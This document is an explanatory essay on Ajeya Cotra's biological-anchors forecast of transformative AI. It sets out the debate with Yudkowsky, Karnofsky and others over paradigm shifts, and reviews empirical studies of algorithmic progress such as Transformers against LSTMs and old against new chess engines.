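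The genome anchor uses the training formula but sets P to 7.5 × 10⁸ instead of 3 × 10¹⁴, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra was sceptical. Mice have genomes of about the same size as ours, so if genome size set the number of examples, training a mouse-like model to learn games quickly would cost less than $3 million, instead of the $200 million in the video game example. She thought somebody would have managed it by then.

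### Choosing the weights

A weight is Cotra's probability that an anchor gives roughly the smallest amount of computation that would work. She starts with the evolution anchor, which requires the most computation. She estimates that training AlphaStar took about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was much more capable than the first animals with neurons. She concludes that there is a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough. She puts the chance at 80% for the long-horizon network anchor's amount or less, because that anchor assumes a model of roughly brain size, an ordinary scaling law and no clever shortcuts for long tasks.

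The remaining choices rest more on intuition. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she expects some combination of shortcuts to reduce a naive horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and thinks a factor of 100,000 or more is less likely. She told Filan that almost all the criticism she received was about the weights. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor would work, and others thought only the evolution anchor would.

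The weights on the anchors affect the near-term probabilities more than the median date. When Cotra weighted every anchor equally, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years stayed about the same, but the chances within 5 and 10 years were quite different.

### Three trends and a date

The date depends on how fast the cost of such a training run falls and how fast budgets rise. Cotra uses three trends, which Epoch AI summarises. Spending on the largest training run reaches about $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it levels off at 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of compute halves every two and a half years and can fall by about six orders of magnitude. For most of the anchors, algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every two to three years.

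She chose the last rate cautiously. Her main evidence was an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Researchers had been competing on that benchmark, so she expected slower gains on a task nobody had yet trained a model to do. She also capped the total gain from algorithms at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, and told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" in choosing the caps. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she spent little time on any of the three trends compared with the requirement.

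A simplified version of the calculation, with constant growth rates, shows how the trends produce a date. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, it buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶, close to what xAI used for Grok 4. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ falls to about 5 × 10³³ by 2025 if it halves every two years. The gap is then about 7.1 orders of magnitude. Spending, prices and algorithms together close about 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, so

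T = 7.1 / 0.42 ≈ 17 years

which puts the crossing in 2042. The same method gives a date in the mid-2030s for the short horizon. For the long horizon it gives one in the 2050s, partly because spending reaches its ceiling in the 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy. Cotra's own curves for prices and algorithms flatten as they approach their limits, so her crossings come later than these.

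She does this for the full range of requirements and adds up the probability that the affordable amount exceeds them:

| By the end of | Probability that the computation is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2036 | just under 20% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The median falls in 2052 or 2053, and Cotra rounds it to 2050 for TAI itself. Her conservative forecast has a median of about 2090, and her aggressive one has a median of about 2040. In hindsight her central date looks late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that it "no longer seems plausible".

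During the interview with Filan, Cotra changed inputs in her spreadsheet and read out the results. With no algorithmic progress, the probability fell from 20% to 12% by 2036 and from about 80% to 60% by 2100. Doubling the budget every year raised the 2036 figure from 20% to 25%. Starting with a budget of $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability within five years from 3% to 10%.

### Where the method assumes smooth progress

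All three trends are smooth curves, with a single value for each year. Cotra allowed for breakthroughs only by gradually lowering the probability that none of the anchors is enough, from 10% to 3% by 2100, as researchers find ways to do what was impossible in 2020. She shared the difference among the anchors. Keeping the probability at 10% lowers the 2100 figure from about 80% to 70% and hardly changes the earlier years. She didn't otherwise let the anchors' weights change over time, for example by giving the lifetime anchor a 5% chance of working in 2020 and a 50% chance by 2080. She thought a breakthrough could make her estimate too late, but that TAI did not depend on one. That claim is the basis of the usual defence of the method against objections about paradigm shifts.

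The assumption of gradual progress affects the compute requirement more than it affects the trends. Some of Cotra's distributions give probability to requirements that companies could already afford to meet in 2020. She thought that if so little computation were enough, somebody would already have trained a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money from something close to one. She therefore reduced the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, to about zero. This reduction shrinks steadily between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so that a requirement of 10²⁵ keeps about half its probability, and requirements above 10²⁷ keep all of it. The adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's, and it raises the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

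Cotra also gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because it could imply a sudden jump. If that anchor were right, AI could go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions in a very short time, and economic growth would rise from about 3% to about 30% "all at once". Cotra thought this conflicted somewhat with the general pattern that technology progresses continuously, and cited work by AI Impacts on the likelihood of a jump around the arrival of AGI. She didn't claim that progress is always continuous or that markets are always efficient.

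This is reasonable if abilities grow gradually with compute. A model with a hundredth of the required computation would then already be very useful, so the lack of such models in 2020 would be good evidence that the requirement was far away. If abilities arrive suddenly, the lack of useful models is much weaker evidence, because models would show few signs of those abilities until shortly before they reached the requirement.

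Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the requirement is low and TAI is therefore near. She then observes that AI is not yet making much money, which is certain if the requirement is high. If progress is gradual, there is only a 10% chance of seeing this when the requirement is low, so her 20% probability falls to about 2%. If progress is sudden, the chance might be 90%, and her probability falls only to about 18%.

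Cotra told Filan that if she had expected sudden progress and put little trust in efficient markets, her dates would have been at least about five years earlier, and perhaps ten. She had already given less weight to scenarios in which a jump was close, partly because they involved a jump, so her forecast can't serve as independent evidence that AI will arrive without one.

Her probabilities rise smoothly from 8% in 2030 to 78% in 2100 because they average over requirements that differ by many orders of magnitude. Even if AI capability jumped suddenly under every one of those requirements, in a different year for each, the average would still be a smooth curve, so the curve isn't evidence of gradual progress either.

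Cotra had some reasons to expect useful AI before TAI. She thought short-horizon models, trained with methods much like those of 2020, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service and routine programming. But she also thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and she suggested that meta-learning had disappointed so far because the models were too small and the horizons too short. On that view, this ability could still arrive suddenly once models were large enough.

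## Would a paradigm shift make such a forecast worthless?

Cotra thought that a breakthrough could bring TAI earlier than her estimate but that TAI did not depend on one. Yudkowsky thinks the date depends mostly on breakthroughs. He made his case in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he argues with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

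1. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind takes at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can graph only the growth of hardware.
3. Data about brains can't fill the gap, because brains and machines use computation in very different ways.
4. Researchers look for the cheapest way to build AGI, so they won't use the one the forecaster assumed.
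5. Therefore a forecast based on brains and current methods is almost useless for timing AGI.

Let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the hardware that AGI needs at that level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when H(t) ≥ R(K(t)). Cotra replaces R(K(t)) with a single trend that starts at her estimate for 2020 and, for most anchors, halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that nobody has observed either of the curves this trend replaces, K(t) and R(K).

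Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If someone calculates that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest people have 190, the law gives a date fifteen years away. Even if the law were true, that date would be worthless, because the 200 is made up. He doesn't think Cotra's wide range of compute requirements solves the problem, because several calculations of the wrong quantity are still wrong, even if one lands near the right answer by luck.

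### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks forecasting AGI from the brain's FLOP/s is no better than forecasting it from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that the energy comparison is silly because they know roughly how food powers nerve cells and how electricity powers chips. They know much less about how brains use computation, and he expects the FLOP/s comparison would look just as silly if they knew more.

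He is also confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't do a thousand sequential steps at once. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy on its computation than physics requires. Jacob Cannell, who commented on the dialogue, thinks the brain is already about as efficient as practical chips can get. Neither energy estimate measures how good the brain's algorithms are.

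According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, Karnofsky would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more power for useful work, if machines were approaching the brain's power use at about the time they started to see and recognise speech, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation meets these conditions.

Scaling laws show that networks make fewer errors when developers train them with more compute, which is a good reason to track computation instead of watts. They are a weaker reason to use the brain's computation as a benchmark, because they compare networks only with other networks and so can't show how much computation a network needs to match a brain. Cotra's evidence on that point includes a comparison between AlphaStar and a honeybee. The two use about the same amount of computation, and she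 judged them about equally impressive, though Astral Codex Ten admits to not understanding what that judgment means.

### This route or a cheaper one

Astral Codex Ten parodies the whole method. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he assumes a ship must be as long as the Moon is wide. He believes that is 350,000 metres, which is wrong by a factor of ten. The longest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres, so ships must grow 1,750-fold. That is 10.8 doublings at 18 years each, so he forecasts spaceships in 2052.

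The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate ship size when he needs rockets. Cotra replies that computation can replace knowledge in a way that ship length can't. With enough FLOP, someone with no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution, and someone who knew nothing about Go strategy could search every possible game. Better ideas reduce the computation needed for what brute force could already do in principle.

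In her 2020 report, Cotra uses a similar argument to deal with cheaper routes. She estimates the cost of one route, a single trained model that would transform the economy, as she put it to Filan, if many copies of it were used everywhere. By the time that route is affordable, she argues, somebody will plausibly have built TAI by that route or by a cheaper one. She applies this both to a collection of separate technologies and to a kind of AI unrelated to today's machine learning. In effect,

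date of TAI = the earliest of the dates at which each route succeeds

If the route whose compute needs Cotra estimated would work, undiscovered routes could make the date earlier but not later, because the first route to succeed sets the date. Yudkowsky's claim that researchers will find a method that needs less compute is therefore compatible with her forecast, if the forecast means "by this date at the latest".

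Cotra treated her forecast as a rough central estimate, not purely as a latest date, after weighing two opposing errors. She thought her probability for 2075 was probably too low, since researchers would likely have found a completely different path by then, and her probability for 2025 was too high, because a few years might not be enough to gather data, test the system and satisfy regulators even if the compute were affordable.

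### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, grants most of what the critics say. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will create TAI through blind trial and error on very long tasks. He expects companies to make money from narrow systems, which will bring in more funding and data. He expects those systems to become gradually less narrow until some combination of them can automate enough research.

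He also contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Cotra shared her report, Kokotajlo, by contrast, had written that her framework was to AI forecasting what real climate models are to climate forecasting.

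Karnofsky uses the framework to judge which probabilities are reasonable:

| TAI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

If Cotra's trends hold, by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by then. He normally translates mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks people who predict TAI bear some burden of proof. By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have done.

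These bounds are loose. Two people who put the chance of TAI by 2060 at 25% and 75% would make quite different plans, and Karnofsky could sympathise with both.

The argument about cheaper routes also supports only the lower end of each range. It gives a reason to think that TAI won't come much later than the crossing date, but not that it won't come much earlier. Karnofsky set his ceiling of 50% for 2036 on other grounds. Every case he had heard for such an early date depended on several uncertain things going right, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within fifteen years. Someone who does expect one can accept all of Cotra's calculations and still reject the ceiling. Karnofsky agreed that if you expect TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the method gives you no positive reason to change your mind.

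### Would brute force work?

The upper bound fails if the approach it assumes can't work. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's spokesman asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that the architecture probably can't produce human intelligence. He suspected that a GPT-style network would stop improving long before anyone scaled it to the size of a brain. He compares this to the position of Moravec, who could forecast the hardware but didn't know what result a given amount of it would produce.

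Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT architecture probably wouldn't be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it probably would be, given decades to develop new ideas and training environments. So the two men disagree about whether a particular technology would work, which a general argument about paradigm shifts can't settle.

The evidence available in 2021 couldn't settle the question either. Kaplan and colleagues had found smooth improvement over about eight orders of magnitude of compute. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement was about eleven orders of magnitude beyond what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, so her extrapolation spanned more orders of magnitude than the data did.

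People who doubt that neural networks would work can fall back on rerunning evolution. Evolution certainly produced human intelligence, so this bound needs weaker assumptions, but it gives a much later date. Cotra let better algorithms cut the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP at most. If the price of compute falls by its full six orders of magnitude, a dollar will buy 10²³ FLOP. One per cent of American GDP was about $200 billion in 2020 and would be about $2 trillion in 2100 at 3% growth a year. That buys

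2 × 10¹² dollars × 10²³ FLOP per dollar = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

which is a fifth of the requirement. The estimate is so uncertain that a shortfall of this size still leaves a good chance that the budget is enough, and Karnofsky cites a figure of about 50% for TAI this century on this anchor alone.

Even Cotra's 10⁴¹ is not a true upper bound, because it counts only the nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that training also needs an environment, and that one rich enough for evolution would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game.

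Kokotajlo's comment suggests handling such doubts inside the model. Someone who thinks the real bottleneck is data, for example, can raise the requirement or slow its fall, and will get a less interesting forecast. This flexibility makes the framework hard to refute but also less informative. Kokotajlo recalls that Cotra's spreadsheet gave a median of about 2030 with his values and 2050 with hers. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't just admit that the intuition came first, and Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. The spreadsheet shows which inputs he and Cotra disagree about, but not whose are better.

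### Why give compute the most weight?

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman defended forecasting from compute. He argued that AI progress comes from compute, research labour and time, and that forecasters should use all three but focus mostly on compute, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. He also thought that compute was partly responsible for better software, since having more of it lets researchers run more experiments and draws them towards methods that need a lot of it.

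Compute and labour have mostly risen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Shulman thought other evidence could separate them. Researchers have run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. They have also studied abrupt changes in hardware, as when graphics chips became available for general computing. He thought hardware tended to account for the larger share of progress in these studies, though software also contributed.

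The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that Shulman should have compared compute with knowledge, not labour. Labour determines how fast knowledge grows, so knowledge still accumulates in a field with a constant number of researchers, and slow growth in labour doesn't show that knowledge hasn't grown much. Her logic is right, so Shulman's case rests on the studies of hardware and software.

Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that paradigm shifts might fit Shulman's picture because each method improves with more compute only up to some point, after which the returns fall off steeply. The main benefit of a new method, he suggested, is that it can keep using more compute after the old one has stopped improving. Scott Alexander, who found this persuasive, sums it up on Astral Codex Ten as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear".

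One of Yudkowsky's examples is a partial test of this. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how customers would rate films, combined 107 separate models. By his account, the contestants had enough compute for a bigger neural network, but wider networks didn't help much and nobody could get deep ones to work. Deep learning was producing most of the breakthroughs in AI from about 2012, so the wait for a paradigm that could use the compute was about five years. That is a small error in a forecast that covers decades, though one example can't show how long the next wait would be.

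Kosoy also found it suspicious that the relation between compute and performance would stay smooth across very different methods. She thought Xu's picture undermined Cotra's neural-network anchors, which assume a brain-sized model trained with 2020 methods. If those methods stop improving well before that size, their successors might need a completely different amount of compute. Shulman's argument is thus a better reason to watch compute than to trust any particular estimate of how much compute TAI needs.

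### Uninformative or too late?

Yudkowsky calls the biological estimate worthless but also says it is predictably too late. His imaginary opponent points out that these claims conflict. If the assumed route would work with about the estimated amount of compute, routes that need less compute make the estimate too late, but it is still a useful upper bound. If the route might fail or need far more compute, the estimate isn't an upper bound, and nobody can tell from it whether AGI will come earlier or later.

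Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and splits his claim in two. He argues that the biological estimate gives forecasters very little information and, separately, that his own view of the field leads him to expect AGI before 2050. In comments on his December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summarised his original reply in the same way, saying that nobody knew the date, that Cotra's premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

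The revised position is consistent, because someone can have independent evidence that a forecast date is too late even if the forecast itself is uninformative. But it weakens his argument that people will search for routes that need less compute. That search makes Cotra's date too late only if her route would work, and he doubts that it would.

A paradigm shift could also mean that AGI arrives later than forecast. Deep learning might be unable to produce AGI, in which case the world could wait decades for the right idea. Or the next paradigm might use more compute than deep learning, just as deep learning uses more than Moravec expected. In 1988 a typical chess program searched through possible moves and needed little or no training, so Moravec had no way to foresee that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs. New knowledge can't raise the amount of compute AGI requires, because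 the old methods are still available, but it can show forecasters that they had underestimated that amount.

Yudkowsky argues for an earlier date using two biological figures, the 10⁴³ operations of evolution and the much smaller number used by a single brain. He suggests that in 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to build AGI than to rerun evolution. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, cut the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expects further ideas to bring it closer to what one brain uses. He offers this argument to people who insist on using biology, but doesn't put much faith in it. His own standard is an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

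Karnofsky agreed that dramatically new approaches were possible but thought it odd to be confident that one would arrive by 2040. Neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the history of AI, and paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress.

The size of the shift matters as much as its direction. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, the crossing comes in 2042 and the gap closes by 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. A new method that needed a tenth of the compute would bring the date forward by only 2.4 years. Bringing it forward to 2030 would take a reduction of about 100,000-fold. Yudkowsky writes that even a modest shift would ruin the calculation if it reduced compute requirements faster than Cotra assumed, but it would ruin only a precise date. The reduction of ten orders of magnitude that he credits to gradient descent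 would ruin an approximate date too. However, that figure is the difference between two estimates of the compute needed for something that nobody had done by either method.

### What this implies about a jump

Cotra's bound is compatible with a jump but can't be used to date one. A method that needs much less compute could appear in any year before the crossing and make AI suddenly more capable. The bound would still be correct because TAI would have arrived early.

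A long wait for a new method could make the jump in capability bigger if compute keeps growing in the meantime, because researchers could apply all of it once they found the method. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for language models, they would have about 3,000 times as much compute after five years. A forecaster could estimate how much compute would be available, but not the year in which someone would find the method.

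On Xu's account there might be no jump, because each new method would take over as the old one levelled off. Yudkowsky expects a shift but doesn't claim to know when. He notes that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, yet two years before they arrived some still said they were fifty years away. He advises planning for no more than two years' warning of AGI, and perhaps less. Karnofsky expects narrow systems to gradually become more general, but this is a guess about how companies will develop AI, and his bounds are also consistent with the opposite guess.

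## Can a better algorithm be counted as extra computing power?

Forecasters who use compute trends treat each new method as a multiplier on effective compute. This let Cotra represent decades of future ideas as a compute requirement that halves every two to three years. The approach works if a method that halves the compute needed for today's models also halves it for much larger ones.

### When the multiplier stays fixed

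Take an old method whose error, measured above the floor that no model can get below, is aC^(−k) when it uses compute C. A new method's error is bC^(−m). The new method matches the old one when it uses an amount C′ such that

b · C′^(−m) = a · C^(−k)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the multiplier M, the number of times more compute the old method needs:

M(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/m) · C^(1 − k/m)

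If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and M is the constant (a/b)^(1/k). On a logarithmic chart, the two error curves are parallel lines. Because the exponents are small, a modest cut in error is equivalent to a large increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the error by 5% at every scale is equivalent to multiplying compute by (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8.

If the new method's exponent is larger, the lines spread apart and M grows with C, so no single compute multiplier describes the new method's advantage. The old method might still match the new method's error in theory, but the compute required would grow faster than anyone's budget. It might also stop improving before it reaches that error, in which case no amount of compute is enough.

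### Yudkowsky's backtests

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tests the multiplier by applying it to the past. If compute requirements halve every two or three years, he argues, then researchers using only methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. The same rate implies that programmers with the technology of 2006 could have built a program that played Go as well as a professional, using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading player in 2016. It also implies that the methods of 2006 could have reproduced anything deep learning could do in 2021 with about fifty times the compute.

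He found this hard to believe, since in 2006 researchers were just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. He didn't run the tests, and his dialogue leaves blank the speech where Open Philanthropy explains why its model fits the past. Kosoy raised similar doubts in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, asking whether support vector machines, a popular method before deep learning, could match modern image classifiers with the same training data and any amount of compute.

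These tests matter because Cotra's requirement means something only if the methods of 2020 could do the job at some price.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Researchers have since run an experiment much like the GPT-2 test. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look back at all the earlier tokens at once.

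*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared three families of small models trained on the same web text: an LSTM that followed the best practice of 2017, a modern Transformer, and a "Retro" Transformer without four later improvements, such as a better way of recording the order of words. The Transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to about 20 million. The paper tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each family and at many sizes, so that poor tuning wouldn't put the LSTM at a disadvantage. It then subtracted an error floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

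The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute at one error level and 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gave a ratio of about 77. In the formula above, 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger.

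Yudkowsky was right about this backtest. He derived a factor of two from the multiplier view, but the experiment suggests a factor nearer 77, or 13 to 19 years of progress at the rate Cotra assumed. Other researchers' estimates for the same switch range from 20 to 60, still far above two. However, training compute now grows fivefold a year, so developers cover a factor of 77 in 2.7 years, and an error that large in the multiplier need not ruin a forecast that spans decades.

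Most of the other changes behaved as the multiplier view requires. The Retro and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent, as did Transformers trained with two different optimisers (procedures for adjusting the parameters). But the gains did not multiply. Measured one at a time, the four later improvements implied a combined gain equivalent to 3.55 times the compute, but the actual gain was 1.33 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. Removing one part from a modern design therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed.

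They found one more gain that grows with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after its model, showed that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. The two recipes need about the same compute at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the newer one has a growing advantage at larger scales. By 2023 using it was equivalent to having about 3.7 times the compute.

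Combined and extrapolated to 2023, these gains total about 3,360-fold since 2012, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period. So some of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas is a couple of old ideas that help more as compute grows.

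The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Transformers that use a mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network) gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs as developers scale them up. They are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, so their yearly gain over that baseline is zero.

The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language-model algorithms, calls it heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain by 2023 could be from 485 to about 36,000. Better tuning might also narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done little research on how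 to tune large LSTMs.

### Old chess engines on new computers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because programs of any age can play each other on the same machine. Paul Christiano asked for such a test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000. Hippke (2021) reported the results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

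Hippke first compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, the leading chess engine. The older version needed 32 times the compute to play as well as the newer one. When he slowed the newer one down instead, the two were level at a factor of about 30, though he played only ten games at that setting. The two factors roughly agree, as they would if plotting each version's strength against the logarithm of compute gave parallel lines. A good home computer became about eight times faster over those years, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three.

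He also tried Rebel 6, one of the strongest engines of the 1990s. The 2021 version of Stockfish played as well as Rebel while examining only 1/800 as many positions per move. Running Rebel on hardware about 200 times faster than its original machine raised its rating by 274 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, but still left it 941 points behind Stockfish. In 1,911 games it drew 18 and won none.

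If Rebel kept gaining 274 points for every 200-fold increase in compute, it would need about 80 million times as much to match Stockfish. In practice it would need far more, because engines gain less from each doubling as they get stronger. Stockfish's advantage is therefore equivalent to 800 times the compute for reaching Rebel's level of play, and at least 80 million times for reaching Stockfish's own level.

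Christiano drew the same lesson in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. For winning the 1995 computer championship, hardware looks more important, because modern software would have cut the compute needed about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of compute well over 1,000-fold. For playing at the level of 2015, software looks much more important, because nobody could scale the old programs that far. Forecasting TAI is like the second case, because no current method has reached the target performance, and this is where a multiplier measured on past performance is least reliable.

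### What the published rates measure

Most published rates of algorithmic progress hold performance fixed at a level that somebody has already reached. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the OpenAI study that Cotra used, set the pattern. It measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the networks themselves and counted compute only until each one matched AlexNet. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. Most of EfficientNet's saving came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the photos.

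The 44-fold figure depends on details of the test. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often changed the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four. The test also measured only the computation needed to match the oldest network's accuracy, which is like measuring how little computation Stockfish needs to play chess at Rebel's level. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the savings they measured.

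Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a formula relating performance to compute and year, and found faster progress in the same field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the general capability of language models from their benchmark results, then looked at how much less compute later models needed to reach the same level. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates, focusing mainly on the compute a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

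| Source | What it measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | about 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | about 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model training, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same years, extrapolated from small models | about 2.1× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models' benchmark results | about 6× |
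| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | about 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, 2026 | about 10× |

These figures are much less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year. Ho also accepts the criticism that his 2024 estimate assumed every developer has equally good software at any given date. Dropping that assumption could reduce the rate by up to a factor of nine.

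He is also suspicious because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to explain the gain that a tenfold yearly improvement implies. The models came out almost six years apart, so the later one should be about a million times more efficient. He thinks much of the rest comes from better data and from methods whose gains grow with scale.

Patel and Han tested the role of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth 12 times the compute and better model recipes 3.7 times. Changing both at once was worth about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44 times,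 so, as with the Transformer's components, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total.

Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text. Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but hurt with enough compute. In that case the multiplier shrinks as C grows and eventually falls below one.

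### Which methods fit

An algorithmic improvement can be counted as a fixed multiple of computing power if it leaves the scaling exponent unchanged. The clearest recent example is Muon, an optimiser worth about 1.4 times the compute across scales when it replaces the usual one, AdamW, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026). Most changes to the Transformer since 2017 seem to be of this kind too.

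The same paper shows that some changes to the Transformer do alter the exponent. Chen and colleagues added layers to a network partway through training. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the enlarged network needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer to match its performance, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵. They tested their curve by training a model with eight times more compute than any model used to fit it, and the result matched their prediction. The multiplier grows only about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute, so treating it as fixed would do little harm over a few orders of magnitude.

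Mixture-of-experts designs may be harder to count as a fixed multiple of computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counted them as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute.

For a change as large as the one from LSTMs to Transformers, the forecaster has to use the whole function M(C). Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, more than twelve orders of magnitude above the 2023 budgets to which researchers have extrapolated. Suppose a new method improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. If the power laws held that far, which nobody has tested, the new method's multiplier would be about 3,000 times larger at Cotra's requirement than at 10²² FLOP. A forecaster who measured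 the multiplier at 10²² FLOP and treated it as fixed would forecast the crossing about eight years too late, at the simplified calculation's rate of 0.42 orders of magnitude a year.

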